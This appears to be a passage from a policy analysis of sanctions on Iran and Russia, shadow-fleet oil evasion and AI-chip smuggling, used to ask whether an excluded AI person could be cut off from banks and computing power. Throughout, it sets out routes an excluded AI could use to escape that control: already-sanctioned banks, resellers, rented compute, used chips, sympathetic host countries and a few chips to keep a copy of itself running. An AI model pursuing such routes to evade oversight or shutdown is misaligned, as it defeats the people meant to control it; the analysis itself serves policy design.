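In late August 2026 the US began a campaign to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Treasury Launches Operation Economic Outcast Against Iran* (2026) notes that the campaign mainly targets foreigners, including those whose business with Iran has no direct US connection, since Americans already faced heavy restrictions.

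On 4 September the US Treasury sanctioned Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank, accusing it of helping Iran move oil revenue from China to Turkey and convert the money into cash and gold. Fortune's *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran transfer oil revenue* (2026) contrasts this with the week before, when the US moved to limit an Egyptian bank's operations in the Emirates but did not sanction it. The administration had promised an "economic D-Day" for countries that might include China and India, but then mostly issued warnings and negotiated.

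The campaign also targeted VTB, which OFAC listed for helping Iran evade sanctions, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*. VTB was already cut off from the dollar over Ukraine, so it had little left to lose. The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* reports that the new listing could expose foreign banks and businesses that deal with VTB to penalties. Each bank that the US cuts off becomes a possible supplier to every other excluded customer, and the US then has to threaten whoever still deals with that bank. An excluded AI would already have a set of such banks to approach.

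In October OFAC tried to make its threats more frightening, which in the inequality means raising p. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that on 5 October OFAC warned foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian ones that it could target them "at any time without advance notification". OFAC also withdrew earlier language saying it would generally contact a bank before finding that the bank had knowingly broken the rules. On 23 November it listed more trading companies in Dubai, Hong Kong and Turkey, and marked their entries with a warning that anyone dealing with them risked secondary sanctions.

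Nobody has yet measured the effect of the campaign on Iran's trade. Experts quoted in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball* thought it could work only if Washington carried out its threats. According to Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, sanctions on the biggest Chinese banks would leave many American companies unable to pay Chinese factories, and could freeze supply chains for electronics and medicines. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, told the newspaper that many companies had ignored threats of secondary sanctions, and asked whether the US wanted to strain its relations with China or the Emirates over this.

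The largest banks therefore have the most to lose and the least chance of a penalty. In 2024 the potential loss mattered more to them, perhaps because Russia was a small market for them. If AI persons became a large market, the low chance of a penalty might matter more. The US has become somewhat bolder with Chinese companies, and in April it listed a major Chinese refinery for the first time, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026).

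### Laws against obeying Washington

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. A company that would be seriously harmed by disobeying them can ask the European Commission for an exemption. The EU extended the statute in 2018, after President Trump withdrew the US from the nuclear agreement with Iran, but the French oil company Total pulled out of Iran anyway.

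A blocking law adds a fine for quitting, so by the inequality, a firm will quit if its expected loss from American penalties is greater than its profit plus the fine. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000, which would hardly matter to the large bank in the table, with its expected loss of $500 million.

In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court said that companies may not cancel contracts to comply with the listed American laws unless they have an exemption. But it also told judges to consider whether enforcing the rule would cause a company disproportionate losses. The telephone company's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

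China adopted similar measures in 2021. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue those who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Separate rules let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese trade with third countries. The big Chinese banks cut back their Russian business in 2024 despite these measures.

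None of these measures was written for AI persons. The EU would have to add any American AI law to its list before the blocking statute applied. The Chinese ministry could act sooner, for instance if the US threatened a Chinese chip company for selling to an AI-run company in Argentina. Either government might object to the US choosing its companies' customers, even if it thought those customers were dangerous.

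### Does the threat wear out?

Every use of secondary sanctions gives other countries a reason to stop depending on the dollar. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions*, studied customs records for Russia's imports from 2016 to 2023. The share priced in yuan rose from 3.7% in the second half of 2021 to 36.3% two years later. Only part of this rise came from Russia buying more from China. Traders moved away from the dollar more for sanctioned industrial goods, and for goods with both civilian and military uses, than for unsanctioned goods. There was no such pattern for the euro, which suggests traders were worried about the US in particular.

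Matvos and Neiman offer the best reply to the worry that sanctions drive countries away from the dollar. They looked for the shortest chain of correspondent banks connecting each pair of banks across borders. In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions had grown sharply, that chain used the yuan far more often in 2025 than in 2021. In other emerging and developing economies, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point, and the dollar's barely changed. Heavily sanctioned countries leave the dollar because they have to, and so far few others have followed.

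This reply is convincing for the dollar today. It would be weaker if AI persons earned a large share of the world's income, because a payment system that accepted them would then attract a lot of business from everyone who traded with them. Most companies can do without a single country like Russia as a customer, but they might not be able to do without a whole class of very productive AIs.

### Which firms need America?

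The leading designers of AI chips and the biggest cloud companies are American, so primary sanctions would bind them directly. Whether secondary sanctions would make foreign firms refuse an excluded AI depends on what those firms sell and to whom.

| Firm | What it could lose | Likely response to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Large foreign chip manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC | Its biggest customers, which are American | Refuse the AI |
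| Foreign cloud company that runs on American chips | New chips, software and American customers | Mostly refuse |
| Large bank, or issuer of a dollar stablecoin | Dollar accounts, or reserves held in US government debt | Refuse |
| Small reseller or data centre | Little, unless its bank takes fright | Often sell, at a higher price |
| Small regional bank with no US accounts | Little | Some would accept |
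| Company already under heavy US restrictions, such as China's Huawei | Little more than it has already lost | Sell if its own government allows it |

These are guesses based on the firms' ordinary business, since nobody has threatened secondary sanctions over sales to AI buyers. They suggest that secondary sanctions could work fairly well on firms at the top of the chip industry, but that resellers would remain the main way around them. How much compute an excluded AI could get through resellers also depends on how many chips China can make for itself.

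The threat also works only if the seller can tell who the buyer is. Executive Order 14114 dealt with this by covering banks that didn't know. If the same rule applied to AI persons, banks would avoid any customer that might be an excluded AI, including lawful companies that only use AI agents to place orders. Newman and Zhang argue in *Secondary effects of financial sanctions* (2024) that companies afraid of foreign enforcement limit their exposure to third countries that might draw them into a sanctions case. Matvos and Neiman found a similar effect inside the sanctioned countries, where unsanctioned banks lost dollar connections along with the sanctioned ones.

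AI persons that had obeyed every rule could suffer in the same way. If banks refused to serve any AI person for fear of serving an excluded one, the law-abiding ones would lose the trade that is supposed to keep them peaceful. A registry that banks could rely on would reduce this problem, provided OFAC promised not to penalise banks that had checked it.

### Would other governments help?

Governments might cooperate more readily against dangerous AIs than they have against Iran or Russia. Iran and Russia have armies and allies, they have goods that other countries need, and many governments don't see them as enemies. But an AI that had become too strong to control would threaten everybody, including the country that sold it the chips.

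The UN sanctions on North Korea are a partial precedent. In 2017 a shared fear of its nuclear programme led China and Russia to vote for severe sanctions, although both had traded with North Korea for decades. The agreement weakened once Russia had something to gain by breaking it. Russia wanted North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

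Countries would gain from trading with AI persons from the start, because the AIs would be selling medicines, software and research. A government might see an individual AI as harmless while it was improving the country's economy. A country that let the AI trade would receive most of the income but bear only part of the danger, which would fall on the whole world. Governments could agree that some AIs must not buy weapons and still disagree about which ones, or about how much compute an AI should be allowed to buy.

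### A country that wants AI customers

*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models sanctions in a world with a third large country that can choose its own side. Its main example is India, which refused to join the expanded sanctions on Russia and then bought far more Russian crude than before, at a discount. The sanctions helped create the discount by leaving Russia with fewer customers.

Similarly, if most of the world refused to trade with an AI person, the AI would have to offer better terms to a country that didn't. That country could collect licence fees, taxes and cheap vaccine designs, and its willingness to trade would become more valuable to AIs each time another country joined the exclusion. This wouldn't happen if every country joined, but the last one to do so would give up the most.

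A small host country would be easy to threaten. Its banks probably depend on a few foreign correspondents, and what happened to Kyrgyzstan's unsanctioned banks suggests that the whole country would suffer for what a few of its banks did. If it earned $300 million a year from AI companies and stood to lose $6 billion without dollar payments, even a 6% chance of losing those payments should persuade it to stop hosting the companies. But a host as large as India or China could retaliate, and sanctions on its main banks would hurt Americans too.

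Argentina falls somewhere in between. If its Congress passed Milei's bill, the country could become an early home for AI-run companies. It is very vulnerable to losing access to dollars, since Argentines save in them and the country often runs short. But Milei is an ally of President Trump, and in 2025 the US Treasury gave Argentina financial support to stop its currency from collapsing. The US government would be reluctant to wreck Argentina's banks a few years later over companies that had not yet harmed anyone.

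The US could instead offer host countries an incentive to police their AIs. It could let AI persons from Argentina own property and sue in American courts only if Argentina registered them, enforced the limits on weapons and compute, and allowed inspections. Argentina would then make more money by policing its AIs than by sheltering the dangerous ones, because registration there would give an AI access to the American market. This should work well on AIs that want to sell to Americans, but it would do nothing about one that already had enough money and only wanted a place to run.

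## How has sanctioned oil kept reaching buyers?

Iran and Russia have kept selling oil under sanctions by moving it on old tankers with hidden owners, disguising its origin and accepting a lower price. Sanctions have stopped many ships and made the trade slower and more expensive, but the two countries have still sold most of the oil. Iran's exports collapsed only in 2026, when the US Navy blockaded its ports.

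Oil is the best-measured case of evasion because tankers are big enough to see in satellite images and several companies track them commercially. The sanctions on Iran and Russia have different aims. The US wants Iran to sell almost no oil, so every barrel that gets through is a failure. The big Western economies wanted Russia to keep exporting oil, so that world prices wouldn't jump, but earn less from it. From December 2022 they let their companies ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold below a price cap. Russia got around the cap by assembling what analysts call the shadow fleet, a group of tankers with no Western owner or insurer.

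### From the oil terminal to the refinery

In early 2022 a tanker called the *Suez Rajan* took on about 980,000 barrels of Iranian crude from another ship near Singapore. A campaign group spotted the transfer in satellite images. US prosecutors later said the people behind the sale had used false location signals and forged documents to hide the oil's origin. The company that owned the ship pleaded guilty in April 2023 and paid a fine of almost $2.5 million. The ship's operator then carried the oil to Texas for the US government to confiscate.

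Most cargoes of sanctioned oil get through. The seller usually works through front companies that hide who they trade for. In November 2026 OFAC listed one of these, H N B Trading, founded in Dubai in June 2023, and linked it to Sepehr Energy, which sells oil for Iran's armed forces. Other front companies own the ships, often one ship each, so that problems with one ship don't affect the others.

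Tankers normally broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions. Some crews switch the transmitter off while they load sanctioned oil, or broadcast a false position. The Polish research institute PISM describes the same manipulation in Russia's shadow fleet, along with hidden owners and transfers at sea.

A ship also needs a flag, meaning registration in a country that is then responsible for its safety. Owners of shadow tankers choose registries that make few checks, and they switch when a registry comes under pressure. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, counts 41 tankers that have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them had switched from Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 have since changed flags, mostly to Russia's. Other ships sail under false flags, which means they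 aren't registered where their owners claim.

Tankers carrying Iranian crude often pump it into other tankers off Malaysia. The second tanker has not been to Iran, and new papers list a different origin for the oil. Ship-to-ship transfers are common and lawful in themselves, so seeing one proves little. But the trade is visible in China's customs data, which have for years shown more crude arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia produces.

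The buyer is typically a "teapot", a small independent refinery in China's Shandong province. China's state-owned refiners have largely avoided buying directly from Iran since the US reimposed sanctions in 2018, according to MarineLink's *Prices for Iranian Oil Stranded at Sea Surge* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions on Iran, estimates that nearly 80% of Iran's oil exports in April went to teapots.

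The US Treasury sanctioned one teapot, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, after it had imported more than $1 billion worth of Iranian oil. The Treasury named three tankers that had carried the oil, the *Nyantara*, the *Reston* and the *Brava Lake*, all of which OFAC had recently listed. Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* cites the case as an example of how the US could punish buyers of Russian oil too.

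### How much Russia sells, and for how much

Estimates of the fleet's size depend on which ships people count. In October 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, put the world's "dark fleet" of sanctioned tankers at about 1,600, according to gCaptain's *U.S. to Allow Dark-Fleet Tankers to Shed Sanctions, Wright Says* (2026). PISM attributes at least 700 ships to Russia. Far fewer load in any one month. KSE Institute found that Russia used 184 shadow tankers and 101 other tankers in October, and that 93% of the shadow tankers were more than 15 years old.

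Shadow tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea in October 2026. These exports were 6% lower than a year earlier, but sanctions weren't the only cause. Wickenden (2026) reports in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that drones have repeatedly attacked the port of Tuapse since May, and that it has loaded no oil products since August. The war in the Gulf had raised oil prices, so Russia still earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude, the most in any month since Wickenden's data begin in January 2022.

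Russia would have earned even more if it had not sold its oil at a discount. In the first week of November, its main export crude sold at Baltic ports for $31 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. That was the widest gap since April 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). But Russian crude delivered to the west coast of India cost $94.38 a barrel, $2.25 less than Brent. The difference of roughly $29 between that price and the Baltic price of about $66 went on freight, insurance and middlemen.

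That $29 discount at the port overstates what sanctions cost Russia. The price agency Argus blamed the wide discount on weak demand and high shipping costs, and shipping had become expensive for everyone. gCaptain reports that moving oil from the Persian Gulf to East Asia cost more than six times as much as before the war. Some of the $29 may also return to Russia, because Russians own some of the ships and trading companies involved.

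### Iran before and after the blockade

Iran exported an average of 1.68 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, according to Kpler, a cargo-tracking company cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Its deliveries to China fell only 7% from the year before, according to Kpler data reported by Iran International, even though the US kept sanctioning more ships and companies. Sanctions may have become more effective just before the war. Khatinoglu reports that loadings in January 2026 were 26% lower than a year earlier.

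After the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran kept most other countries' ships out of the Strait of Hormuz but continued to export its own oil. The US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports on 13 April. Another tracking company, Vortexa, estimated that Iran's exports fell 89%, from nearly 1.9 million barrels a day in March to 209,000 in May (Gulf News, *Tightened sanctions and shipping curbs slash Tehran’s crude flows to six-year low*).

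An interim peace deal let exports recover in June, but US sanctions returned in early July, and by late August the blockade was cutting shipments again. By 8 October Iran was exporting no oil, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Has Few Options to Circumvent the U.S. Blockade*. Its remaining income came from oil already on ships off Malaysia and China, and that oil was about to run out. OFAC listed 22 more tankers linked to Iran that month (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Sanctions 22 More Tankers in Crackdown on Iran’s Shadow Fleet*), but by then warships were doing more than sanctions to stop Iran's exports.

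The blockade succeeded where years of listings had not, because the navy only had to stop ships from leaving one stretch of coast. It didn't have to persuade anyone to refuse the oil or find out who owned a ship. But a blockade is an act of war, so it is hardly an ordinary way to enforce sanctions.

The teapots buy Iranian oil because it is usually cheap, and they stop when it isn't. In early July, Iranian crude sold for $2 to $3 a barrel less than Brent, while legal crude from Iraq, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates sold for $5 to $8 less. MarineLink reports that the teapots bought the legal oil. By late July, Iranian sellers were offering about $5 off, and loaded tankers were still idling off Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Iranian oil hoard swells off Malaysia on weak Chinese demand* (2026). Prices rose again in August as the blockade reduced supply.

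### What happens to a tanker after it is listed

Sanctions on individual tankers had strong early results. By July 2024, only three of the 53 tankers that Western governments had listed over Russian oil had loaded a cargo since being listed, according to Fortune's *53 Russian oil tankers are currently drifting empty and idle* (2024). Most of the others were drifting or at anchor.

In *The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations*, the most detailed later study, Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska (2026) compared 144 shadow tankers listed by the US but not the EU with 195 listed by the EU but not the US. They measured each ship's activity in the 180 days before its listing and in two consecutive 180-day periods after it, leaving out the grace period that governments allow for finishing existing business. The table gives their results for crude oil.

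| Measure | 180 days before | 180 days after | Next 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-listed: crude carried (million barrels a day) | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| US-listed: average voyage | 20 days | 38 days | 39 days |
| US-listed: voyages with a ship-to-ship transfer | 3% | 73% | 50% |
| EU-listed: crude carried (million barrels a day) | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| EU-listed: average voyage | 25 days | 30 days | 31 days |
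| EU-listed: voyages with a ship-to-ship transfer | 5% | 8% | 6% |

The US-listed ships at first carried three quarters less crude, then recovered about half of that loss. Their voyages were still almost twice as long, so Russia would need almost twice as many ships to deliver the same amount of oil. US-listed tankers carrying refined products such as diesel did much worse. By the second period they were carrying 91% less and visiting 11 ports, down from 96.

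The amount of crude carried by the EU-listed ships fell more slowly but ended up at half its earlier level. Missing ships may explain part of that late decline, because only some of the ships had been on a list long enough to have a second period. The study also compares two groups of listed ships with each other, which makes it harder to separate the effect of listing from changes in the whole market.

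Brookings data on 134 US-listed tankers also suggest that listing sharply reduced shipments at first, but that they later recovered. The tankers carried an average of 35 million barrels a month out of Russia in 2023 and 2024, but only 7 million in 2025. The volume rose again in 2026, most clearly in July.

Sanctions on a tanker don't keep its oil from buyers if another tanker can carry it. *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, 2025) compared February to July 2025 with the same months of 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. Shipments on tankers that the US had put on its sanctions list were down by about 80%, while shipments on unlisted tankers were up by a similar percentage. Brooks and Harris caution that these are correlations, but they are what one would expect if Russia had moved cargo from listed tankers to unlisted ones.

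Russia has easily found replacement ships. Its shadow fleet grew from fewer than 100 ships in February 2022 to 343 about three years later, or by roughly seven a month, according to Brookings' *The race to sanction Russia's growing shadow fleet*. Greek shipowners sold Russia more of these ships than anyone else. On 10 January 2025, the US sanctioned 183 vessels. At seven a month, Russia would have needed more than two years to replace them.

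Russia also learned to use tankers that were already under sanctions. By October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of its seaborne oil, unsanctioned shadow tankers carried about 3%, and tankers with Western owners or insurers carried the rest. Wickenden found that the number of shadow tankers flying false flags fell from 112 to 40 in a year, while the share of the shadow fleet's Russian oil carried under Russia's own flag rose from 6% to 47%. A ship with a powerful government behind it has less need for a disguise, and the same would be true of an excluded AI if a large country openly took its side.

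### Why American listings have more effect

An EU listing bars a ship from EU ports and European services, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). A tanker sailing from the Baltic to India with Russian insurance can manage without either. A US listing also brings the threat of secondary sanctions on the port that lets the ship unload, the refinery that buys the oil and the bank that handles the payment. On the day of a large US listing in January 2025, two Russian tankers sat idle in the Yellow Sea because China's Shandong Port Group had turned them away, according to CEPA's *A Silver Bullet for Russia Sanctions*.

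Indian buyers responded in much the same way. Katinas and colleagues found that India's share of the crude on US-listed ships fell from 37% to 10% and then to 6%, while its share on EU-listed ships stayed above half throughout. The study's country volumes don't match its totals for the US-listed ships, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the contrast is large.

Britain's listings work much like the EU's, and their separate effect is almost impossible to measure. In August 2026 Britain had listed 627 tankers, and the EU had also listed at least 573 of them. The shipping site Sea and Job reports that UK-listed tankers carry less Russian crude than before but still deliver it to five main ports in countries that haven't joined the sanctions.

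By Brookings' count, the US added no Russian tankers to its sanctions list between January 2025 and August 2026, while the EU and Britain had listed 524 that the US had not. Brookings thinks American listings are losing their effect because the US hasn't punished companies that deal with listed Russian ships. This is plausible, but the recovery in 2026 came when the war had made oil scarce, which gave buyers another reason to take the risk.

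In October the US began to authorise sales of sanctioned tankers to investors who would use them for lawful oil, and OFAC can consider removing ships from its sanctions list case by case. FleetLeaks' *US Lifting Sanctions on "Dark Fleet" Vessels* (2026) quotes an analyst who expected this to add little capacity, because many of the sanctioned ships were already carrying restricted oil.

### Late deliveries and known culprits

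Iran has lost money to delays, but few sales. Oil from Kharg Island, its main export terminal, typically takes about two months to reach northeastern China, and the sellers wait another two months for payment, according to Kpler estimates reported by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. A direct voyage would take about three weeks. But once enough ships are on the way, oil arrives every day no matter how long each voyage takes. An AI waiting for its first chips would lose more from a delay of several months, especially if its rivals were improving meanwhile.

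Analysts can readily detect that sanctioned oil is still being traded. In April 2026 TankerTrackers, a firm that studies satellite images, found that Iran had loaded at least 4.6 million barrels during the US blockade and that another four million appeared to have crossed its line. Iran International's *More Iranian crude appears to evade US blockade* (2026) reported the figures within two weeks of the blockade's start.

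Following a particular cargo to its buyer is harder. KSE Institute could not identify the destination of 47% of the shadow fleet's shipments in October. Adomaitis and Ghaddar (2026) reported in *US Naval Blockade Hammers Iran Oil Exports, Forces Floating Storage* that, with some Iranian tankers switching off their trackers, nobody could measure how much crude was reaching customers.

Ships often keep sailing after they are identified as carrying sanctioned oil. Of the 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag, 40 were already under sanctions somewhere. The governments that could stop these ships mostly don't want to, because they buy the oil or fear higher prices, so better detection alone wouldn't make them act.

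### Would the same methods work for chips?

Oil sanctions exclude sellers such as Iran, which has to hide where its oil came from and sells it at a discount. An excluded AI would be a buyer, so it would have to hide where the goods were going and would pay a premium. Four features of the oil trade have helped sellers evade sanctions, and chips and rented computing share only some of them.

| What helps sanctioned oil | Advanced chips | Rented computing |
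|---|---|---|
| Crude is interchangeable and easy to relabel | Serial numbers identify individual chips | No goods change hands |
| Many producers sell similar oil | Few makers, but many resellers | A few very large providers and many small ones |
| China is a large and willing buyer | A large country would have to be a willing supplier | A large country would have to be a willing host |
| Old tankers are cheap | Chips fit on ordinary aircraft | Nothing to transport |

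Iranian crude is hard to identify once someone has blended it with other oil, and within weeks a refinery turns the blend into petrol, which destroys the evidence. A chip keeps its serial number and may stay in the same rack for years. An inspector who found it could ask the maker who first bought it, then ask that buyer where it went. This makes chips easier to trace than oil, but only if inspectors can get into the building, and by then the AI may have used the chip for months.

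The small number of chip makers is the best reason to expect chip sanctions to work better than oil sanctions. Iran owns its wells, so it can keep pumping oil despite US sanctions. An excluded AI owns no chip factory, so for most new chips it would depend on a few manufacturers, which can cut off any reseller they distrust. The manufacturers have less control once the chips are sold, however. Russia built its fleet partly from old tankers that Greek owners no longer wanted, and an AI could likewise look for used chips that data centres were replacing.

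A willing trading partner matters as much for chips as for oil. Without China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, Iran would have had few customers for its crude. But the teapots bought elsewhere as soon as legal oil was cheaper. Similarly, a chip reseller with plenty of lawful customers would have little reason to risk dealing with an excluded AI unless the AI offered more than they did. This would be easiest when chips were plentiful and hardest during a shortage.

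Chips are easier to ship secretly than oil. A very large tanker holds about two million barrels, worth $190 million at $95 a barrel. At $30,000 a chip, the same money buys about 6,300 chips, which would fit on one large cargo aircraft even when built into servers. No satellite could pick that aircraft out from the others at a busy airport. Iran also has to keep selling oil to pay its bills, which gives the US a new chance to catch it every day, whereas an AI could stop buying once it had enough chips.

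Renting computing power requires no shipment. The chips stay with their lawful owner, so customs inspections and serial number checks would find nothing wrong. Only the provider could notice that the customer is really an excluded AI, or a company acting for one. But the AI would need the provider's cooperation every day, and a provider that learned the truth could cut it off in minutes, which nobody could do if the AI already had its own chips in a friendly data centre.

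## Would exclusion from computing power hold?

An exclusion could probably keep an AI person from gathering the tens of thousands of chips it would need to train a stronger successor, but probably not from getting the few it needs to run. The nearest real test is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. It uses export controls instead of blocking, and its target is a large country with its own chip factories, but it covers the chips an excluded AI would want.

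### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Packaging firms join the chips to memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then build them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. Some servers go straight to the big cloud companies. Others pass through distributors and resellers before they reach a data centre, which may use the chips itself or rent them out.

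Each seller in this chain can check its buyer, but it usually sees only the next buyer along.

| Seller | Its usual customers | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Chip designers | Who is ordering a new chip, and for whom |
| Chip designer | Server makers and large cloud companies | Whether orders match data centres that exist |
| Server maker | Cloud companies, distributors, data centres | Who claims to be the final user, and where |
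| Reseller | Almost anyone | The customer's name and bank |
| Data centre or cloud company | Tenants who rent chips | Who pays, how many chips they use and when |

The few firms at the top of the chip supply chain are easy to supervise, but they are furthest from the chips' final users. Cloud companies are closest to those users, but there are many of them and some are small.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the US government certify distributors, require the use of approved shipping companies and replace paper waybills with digital ones, which are harder to forge. These measures would make it harder to divert servers on their way to a customer, but they wouldn't stop the customer from renting the servers to an excluded AI after delivery.

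Large orders get more scrutiny than small ones, and nobody sends inspectors to check a single server. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, mentions a $120 million order big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff.

### How many chips get through

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

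Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the later estimate, multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold in a year. They took both figures from investigative journalism, and both are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's account of the method, there might have been 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which gives a total between about 8,000 and 1.8 million. They used a computer model to draw random values from these ranges many times and find which totals were most likely.

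Epoch AI repeated this calculation with newer data and added a second one based on public allegations of chips leaving lawful channels in 2024 and 2025. Those allegations came to almost 300,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning computing power equal to that many of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI subtracted some for allegations that might be false and added some for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. The grey-market calculation gave about 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

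Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had already extended the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI converted the estimates into numbers of physical chips so that readers could compare them.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
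| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. The allegations are better evidence, but estimating total smuggling from them requires guessing how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, the 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged would imply a total of 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%.

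Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is some 750,000 chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. In trade statistics, China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They point out that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

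Ordinary servers explain part of this gap. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server. The average jumped in 2026, and legal sales could explain some of that rise. Baker McKenzie reports that since January the US has considered case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips such as the H200, a successor to the H100. The statistics are convincing evidence of a large trade but can't show exactly how much of it was smuggling.

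Smuggled chips cost more, though not prohibitively. In two of Epoch AI's cases, servers that cost $180 million from the manufacturer sold for $230 million, and others that cost $50 million sold for $103 million. Reselling smuggled chips isn't a crime in China, so buyers there can find dozens of sellers.

The controls have still had an effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had only about 9% of the world's computing power, including the smuggled chips but not whatever its companies rented abroad.

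### False labels and dummy servers

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that shipped chips from the United States to China. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors said that from October 2024 to May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their buyers. More than $50 million of the money for the chips came from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men and alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

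The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that did reach China, based on Hsu's plea deal. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, so one of the two chip models in the case was about to become legal to export with a licence.

In a much larger case, the largest of 2026, a New York grand jury indicted Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor on 17 March. The indictment stayed sealed for two days, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). CFO Dive reported that each man is charged with conspiring to break export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. These are allegations. The sales manager was still at large when prosecutors announced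 the case.

Converge Digest reports allegations that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the servers travelled through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where workers repacked them and sent them to China with false documents. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer had nowhere near enough space to store or use what it was ordering.

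The defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers in case someone inspected the buyer's premises. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that surveillance video showed workers loosening the labels on real servers with hair dryers and moving them to fake ones. This would have deceived an inspector who checked for missing servers by counting labels.

A third investigation shows how long a shortfall can go unexplained after it is found. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US officials had been suspicious since 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) still described the matter as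 an investigation. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Investigators noticed Megaspeed and the alleged Supermicro scheme partly because tens of thousands of chips are hard to account for. The smallest case in Epoch AI's database involves a college student and six of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An AI that wanted only to keep a copy of itself somewhere safe would need about that many.

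### Renting instead of smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in Malaysia or Thailand, because the controls covered the movement of chips and rented chips stay where they are. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, traces the change of policy to July, when the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored almost as high on benchmarks as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining some banned chips illegally and of using others remotely through somebody in Thailand. Within days, BIS's enforcement staff began to list the countries where Chinese firms rented chips.

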